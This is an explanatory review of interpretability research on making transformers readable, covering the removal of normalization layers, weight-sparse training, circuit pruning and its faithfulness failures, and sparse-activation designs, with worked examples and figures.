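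Removing LayerNorm disabled the confidence neurons, as the theory predicts. Baroni and colleagues found the same three in the original and norm-free versions of GPT-2 Medium. Setting them to their average activation raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the norm-free model. The norm-free model was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. The researchers doubt that disabling these neurons explains the whole difference.

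Removing the norms also prevented a sharp increase in the length of the first token's vector. In the original GPT-2 Medium, that length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, but in the norm-free model it stayed between roughly 300 and 500, even in runs without the added loss term. The share of heads with an attention sink fell only from 55% to 45%, which fits the evidence from other models that sinks don't depend on extreme activations.

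### Does the new model explain the old one?

Baroni and colleagues say their models can stand in for the originals, but only with caution because the internals aren't identical. Heimersheim is less concerned, since the main goal was a complete understanding of any capable language model. The differences matter more to an auditor, who usually has to assess one particular model. The norm-free copy lacks the original's way of regulating confidence, and nobody has tested whether a hidden behaviour would survive the fine-tuning unchanged. An auditor could use the copy to find candidate explanations, but would then have to test each one by intervening on the original.

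In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 norms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that had a piecewise-linear activation function and a sparser form of attention. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the norm-free model got 5,000 steps of extra training that the comparison model didn't.

With no final norm, an exact formula gives how far the last vector can move before the model's choice between two tokens changes. If token $y$ leads token $t$ by a margin $m$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are their unembedding vectors, the choice is safe as long as no coordinate changes by as much as

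$$\frac{m}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}.$$

Somani used LayerNorm removal in a formal proof about a small circuit that chooses between single and double closing quotes on 1,280 prompts. To make the proof feasible, Somani also replaced the circuit's attention head with a short program that can be checked by hand. Before that replacement, removing the two heads first identified for the task left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct, so the model had another way to choose the quotes. The proof holds for the modified circuit, and Somani doesn't claim that the original model works the same way.

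### Training without norms, and larger models

Developers could avoid the mismatch by training the released model without norms from the start. Researchers already train some toy models this way. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers without RMSNorm. When the norm was included, the qualitative patterns were the same, but the differences between architectures were smaller.

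DynamicTanh and the more recent Derf let larger models train without normalization, but they don't make attribution exact. Both apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, so the output isn't the sum of what each contribution would produce alone. With tanh, for example, two components that each write 1 to the same coordinate produce $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ together, while their separate outputs sum to $\tanh(1)+\tanh(1) = 1.52$. Baroni and colleagues and Kanavalau and colleagues note that such functions, unlike a fixed scale, can't be merged into the next weight matrix.

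No published work appears to have removed the normalization layers from a pretrained language model larger than GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues started on the Pythia models but ran out of time. They gave the 2026 conference version of their paper a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The accompanying slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question.

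Massive activations may be an obstacle to removing normalization. In Llama 2 7B, a fixed scale suited to ordinary tokens would leave the first token's vector more than 200 times too long, compared with less than ten times in GPT-2 Medium. Fine-tuning would have to shrink these activations before the norms could be removed. Models with gated attention might be easier to convert because their massive activations are already much smaller.

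## Training models to be readable through sparsity

Removing LayerNorm simplifies how contributions add up, but each neuron still connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. A more direct approach is to train a model with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. They start from the idea that an ordinary (dense) model approximates a much larger network with few connections, and uses superposition to fit it into too few neurons. If each neuron has only a few connections, training is less likely to mix many features in one neuron or spread one feature over many.

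### Holding most weights at zero

Most of the models have a GPT-2-style architecture with 8 layers and 2,048 residual coordinates, and they learn from synthetic Python code. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary AdamW step on every weight.
2. In each matrix, keep a fixed fraction of the entries, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of $(0.9, -0.05, 0.3, -0.7)$ gives $(0.9, 0, 0, -0.7)$.
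3. Over the first half of training, lower the fraction gradually from 1 to its target.

AdamW still computes an update for weights that are at zero, so they can become nonzero again. The rule also covers biases and embeddings. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations, by absolute value, wherever a block reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes internally.

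Requiring most weights to be zero makes the coordinates of the residual stream special under any optimizer, because a general rotation would turn a sparse weight matrix into a dense one and so break the constraint. Gao and colleagues set Adam's $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, ten million times the usual value, which weakens the separate scaling of small gradients that makes Adam axis-dependent. They found that kurtosis in the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser. They interpret this as sparser activations, although a few outlier coordinates would also raise kurtosis.

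They chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zero would keep a special meaning in the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which turns $(4,0,0,0)$ into $(3,-1,-1,-1)$, whereas RMSNorm leaves the zeros in place. RMSNorm's learned scales can also be multiplied into the next matrix without creating new nonzero weights. Absorbing LayerNorm's subtraction in the same way would make zero weights nonzero.

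The one part that remains dense is a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token using only the current token. It is simple to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. Some of the models also use learned attention sinks, which made the attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss.

### Pruning to a circuit

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. Each node in a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads or writes a residual coordinate. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

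The search gives each node a learned number $\tau_i$ and keeps the node only if that number is positive. It fixes each removed node at its average activation over the pretraining data. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The main measure of readability is the number of edges left, averaged over tasks.

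### How a sparse model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the circuit for this task as the clearest example of the approach. It works in four steps:

1. The embeddings of the two opening tokens, a bracket followed by a double or a single quote, write to separate residual coordinates.
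2. In the first MLP block, neuron 985 becomes positive for either token, so it detects quotes. Neuron 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
4. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote, copies its type and raises the score of the matching closing quote.

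Suppose the attention score is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 19 other tokens. The softmax then gives the quote $e^8/(e^8+19) \approx 0.994$ of the attention. If the value is $+1$ for a double quote, $-1$ for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about $+0.994$ or $-0.994$, whatever the other tokens are. With 1,000 other tokens, the quote's share would fall to about 0.75, which would weaken the signal but not change its sign.

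The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They checked their descriptions by patching activations, and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

The description is slightly simplified. Replacing the query with a constant on all pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when the query was set to zero. A constant therefore accounts for most of what the query does, but not all of it. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the pretraining distribution.

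The researchers tested the circuit for closing nested lists more stringently, by using it to predict the model's mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another compares the average with a threshold to determine whether to close one list or two. If this is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model treats the list as flat. Both predictions held in the full model. Very long nested lists also caused this mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a related method.

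This circuit is harder to isolate, though. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

### What sparsity costs

When a sparse and a dense model had the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

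If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. A given level of readability therefore requires giving up less capability as models grow, at least in the range tested. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

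This method takes much more compute than any other discussed so far. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use, while Outlier-Safe Pre-Training slowed training by 2%. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered at random don't form such blocks. On an H100, the units for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and all the other units together about 60 trillion. Better software and fewer dead neurons would reduce the gap between sparse and dense models, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized chips couldn't close it, because routing each weight individually takes up space on the chip.

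The team concludes that it is infeasible to train frontier models this way or to use the method to interpret them fully. Leo Gao, the paper's lead researcher, says in a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the clean circuits come at "a terrible cost". Gao also calls the need to pretrain a special model a downside. The team suggests building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger dense models use similar circuits. It also suggests studying a dense model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

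### Bridges to a dense model

For the second suggestion, the sparse model has to correspond to a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues train it together with a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's activations $h_i^{\text{dense}}$ into sparse ones, and a linear decoder $g_i$, which converts them back. In addition to the ordinary loss, training uses three terms:

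- The encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
- If the dense model processes the text up to point $i$ and the sparse model finishes, the predictions should match those of the dense model. With $S_i$ for the rest of the sparse model and $y^{\text{dense}}$ for the dense model's predictions, the term is $\mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{dense}},\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{\text{dense}}))\big)$.
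- The predictions should also match if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense layers would work, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer, so training covers only those that switch once between sparse and dense.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. If the channel has activation $a_t$ at token $t$ and would have $a'_t$ in a contrasting text, they add $\alpha\,(a'_t-a_t)\,r$ to the dense activations, where $r$ is the bridge's row for that channel and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. For a string opened with a double quote, shifting the quote-type channel steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single closing quote. The effect was weaker in a second task, where the change was meant to make the dense model end a line with a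 colon instead of a line break.

These experiments used one 4-layer dense model, two tasks and hand-picked channels. They show that a readable channel can correspond to a direction the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes that direction through the same circuit, which an auditor would also need to know.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ of an existing model by the product of two sparse matrices. For an input $h$, this gives

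$$hW \approx \sum_i (h\cdot a_i)\,b_i,$$

where each $a_i$ and $b_i$ has few nonzero entries. Each term is a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others, and researchers can remove it separately. As a control, Yan and colleagues also factored a matrix exactly into dense vectors. The circuits then needed more edges, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix into units.

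Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with sparse factors gave a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after the nonzero entries were fine-tuned. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The factored model needed 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the model trained from scratch needed 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch had almost no effect or improved performance. The factored model's circuits passed this test, in which removal should hurt performance, on all four tasks.

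Both models had about 32% of the usual number of nonzero weights, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison doesn't include the cleanest circuits. The fine-tuned copy also differs from the original GPT-2. In the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful to an auditor only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this by repeating the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the reduction was smaller.

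Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The circuit for choosing the correct pronoun, a task the model had learned, took about 10 nodes. A search over thousands of nodes can evidently assemble behaviour that the original model doesn't have.

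Some circuits for real tasks were misleading too. In one, a head attended equally to all tokens, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. In another, a node responded to male names before pruning but to female names afterward.

The clearest failure was on a task with two names in each sentence, where the correct pronoun matches the first name. Pruning used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model couldn't have been relying on that shortcut, because it was 81% accurate when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

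Normalization contributes to the problem. Suppose the full model's final vector has length 100 and a component of 10 towards the right answer, while a pruned circuit's final vector has length 5 and a component of 2. The final norm rescales both vectors to the same length, so the circuit's component becomes four times as large as the full model's, even though it was only a fifth as large before. When Drori fixed the norm's scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. This change improved their accuracy on same-gender sentences in a large model but worsened it in a smaller one.

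Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself makes models more readable. Gao and colleagues had also warned that their test was imperfect, and that early attempts to replace removed nodes with randomly drawn activations were much less successful.

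### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning altogether. For one weight at a time, they find the tokens where removing it changes the model's predictions most. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs that try to describe those tokens. To test a description $f$, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies and measure how much of the damage this prevents:

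$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_0}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss when the weight acts only where $f$ applies. The same calculation for the opposite description, "not $f$", should recover almost nothing. A description passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of all tokens. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model mattered only at the words "import" and "from". Its description recovered 100% of the effect and the opposite recovered none.

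The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights whose descriptions passed when tested on new text. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions had a reliably high average over ten separate samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with Drori's architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
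| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the looser test. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Under the stricter test, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still lack a reliable description.

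Sparsity also leaves fewer weights to explain. In a dense model with a million weights, explaining 1.5% of them leaves 985,000 unexplained. If training sets 98% of the weights to zero, as in Drori's sparse model, only 20,000 remain, and explaining 9.6% of those leaves about 18,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of sparse models, because a dense model of the same size spreads its computation over many more weights. Each weight therefore has a smaller effect, which is harder to measure and describe.

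The string-closing circuit shows how much the results depend on the form of the description. One of its weights stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. Descriptions that could refer only to the current token scored at best −0.98 on a scale where 0.75 is a pass, because the same quote mark can open or close a string. When descriptions could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Other weights may fail only because the programs used as descriptions can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a passing description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

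### Interference weights

Dense models pose a further problem for anyone who reads weights directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, so that every path from input to output is a fixed product of matrices. If token $i$ has embedding $e_i$ and token $j$ has unembedding vector $u_j$, the direct effect of $i$ on the score of $j$ is

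$$V_{ij} = u_j\cdot e_i.$$

Turner and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight. With 4,096 tokens there are about 16.8 million virtual weights, but the vectors have only 256 coordinates each, or 2.1 million numbers in all. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and some take values that serve no purpose. They call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

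In their example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. An auditor who ranked the weights by size would put it first and might look for a function it doesn't have.

Turner and colleagues therefore ranked virtual weights by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. In this ranking, "utions" fell far down the list and "E" rose to second place. Across the whole model, including connections to and from transcoder features, removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by just under 0.1 nats.

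That still leaves about 50 million virtual weights to explain in a model with 2.9 million parameters. A better ranking wouldn't help much, because nearly half of the weights Turner and colleagues sampled lowered the loss on average. They suspect that progress will depend on finding better units than tokens and transcoder features.

Leo Gao says the main advantage of weight-sparse training is the absence of interference weights, because most connections are exactly zero and can't carry accidental effects. This guarantee applies to connections between nodes. In the more complex circuits that Gao and colleagues found, a concept could still be spread over several nodes that also had other functions, so connections between concepts may not be as free of interference.

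### Sparse activations without sparse weights

Developers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 5-layer models on children's stories with the MLP

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)),$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most 8 are active at each token. Weak activations can't persist out of sight, as they could in SoLU models.

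To rate each neuron, a language model described it from its strongest activations, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy averaged 86.6% for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached 66.7%, so the extra neurons account for little of the improvement.

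For 14 of 15 further predictions, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the model's confidence in the next token, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The researchers didn't report circuit sizes for a dense model. They also set all neurons outside the circuit to zero, as Drori had done when pruning produced misleading circuits.

They also trained 35 models with different widths and sparsity levels and fitted the loss by

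$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the number of residual coordinates. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and a layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The cost in neurons is higher when the comparison is with a dense model, since the main model needs eight times as many to reach the same loss. It also has to compute every neuron's input before it can select the top 8, so a wider layer takes more compute even though few neurons are active.

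Korznikov and colleagues mainly intend the model as a testbed for other tools, which should be able to recover the known set of sparse units in its MLPs. On one layer, transcoders recovered the neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. The researchers also trained a dense layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, some with unrelated meanings. This supports the view that dense neurons become hard to read because they compress a larger sparse network.

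### Single-neuron linear experts

A model can avoid most of the extra compute if it selects neurons before evaluating them. Mixture-of-experts models already do this with whole MLP blocks, called experts, which a small router selects for each token. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026), each expert is a single neuron with no activation function. The output is

$$\sum_{i\,\text{selected}} g_i\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot z)\,w_i^{\text{out}},$$

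where $z$ is the layer's input and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives to neuron $i$. The layer has several parallel channels, each of which selects eight neurons. To choose among a million neurons, the router doesn't need a million separate scores. It computes two lists of 1,000 and identifies each neuron with a pair of entries, one from each list.

After routing, the layer is just a linear map built from a few neurons. Adding an activation function to the neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

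This is the main counterexample to the idea that a more readable model must be less capable. Schug compared models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained with equal compute, at four budgets from $10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Models with the new layer in place of every MLP had better perplexity than models with dense layers and were competitive with two mixture-of-experts designs. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the new layers' parameters.

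Even with the same number of operations, a sparse model could take longer to train than a dense one because current processors are more efficient at dense arithmetic. Its unused parameters also still take up memory. All four compute budgets are tiny compared with those of frontier models.

Schug examined readability only in a 4-layer model trained on children's stories, where tokens with related meanings tended to activate similar sets of neurons. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the sets for names resembled those for pronouns. To test whether the sets affect the model's predictions, Schug used prompts such as "The turtle was", which "slow" would complete based on the training stories, and replaced the router's selection of neurons with the one from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction only moderately towards the other noun's adjective.

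The circuits are simpler in form, since each is linear once the router has selected its neurons, but Schug didn't measure whether they are smaller or easier to explain than those of a dense model. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without changing its training, which sets a demanding standard for the new design. The design also leaves attention dense, so an auditor would still need other tools to explain how information moves between tokens.
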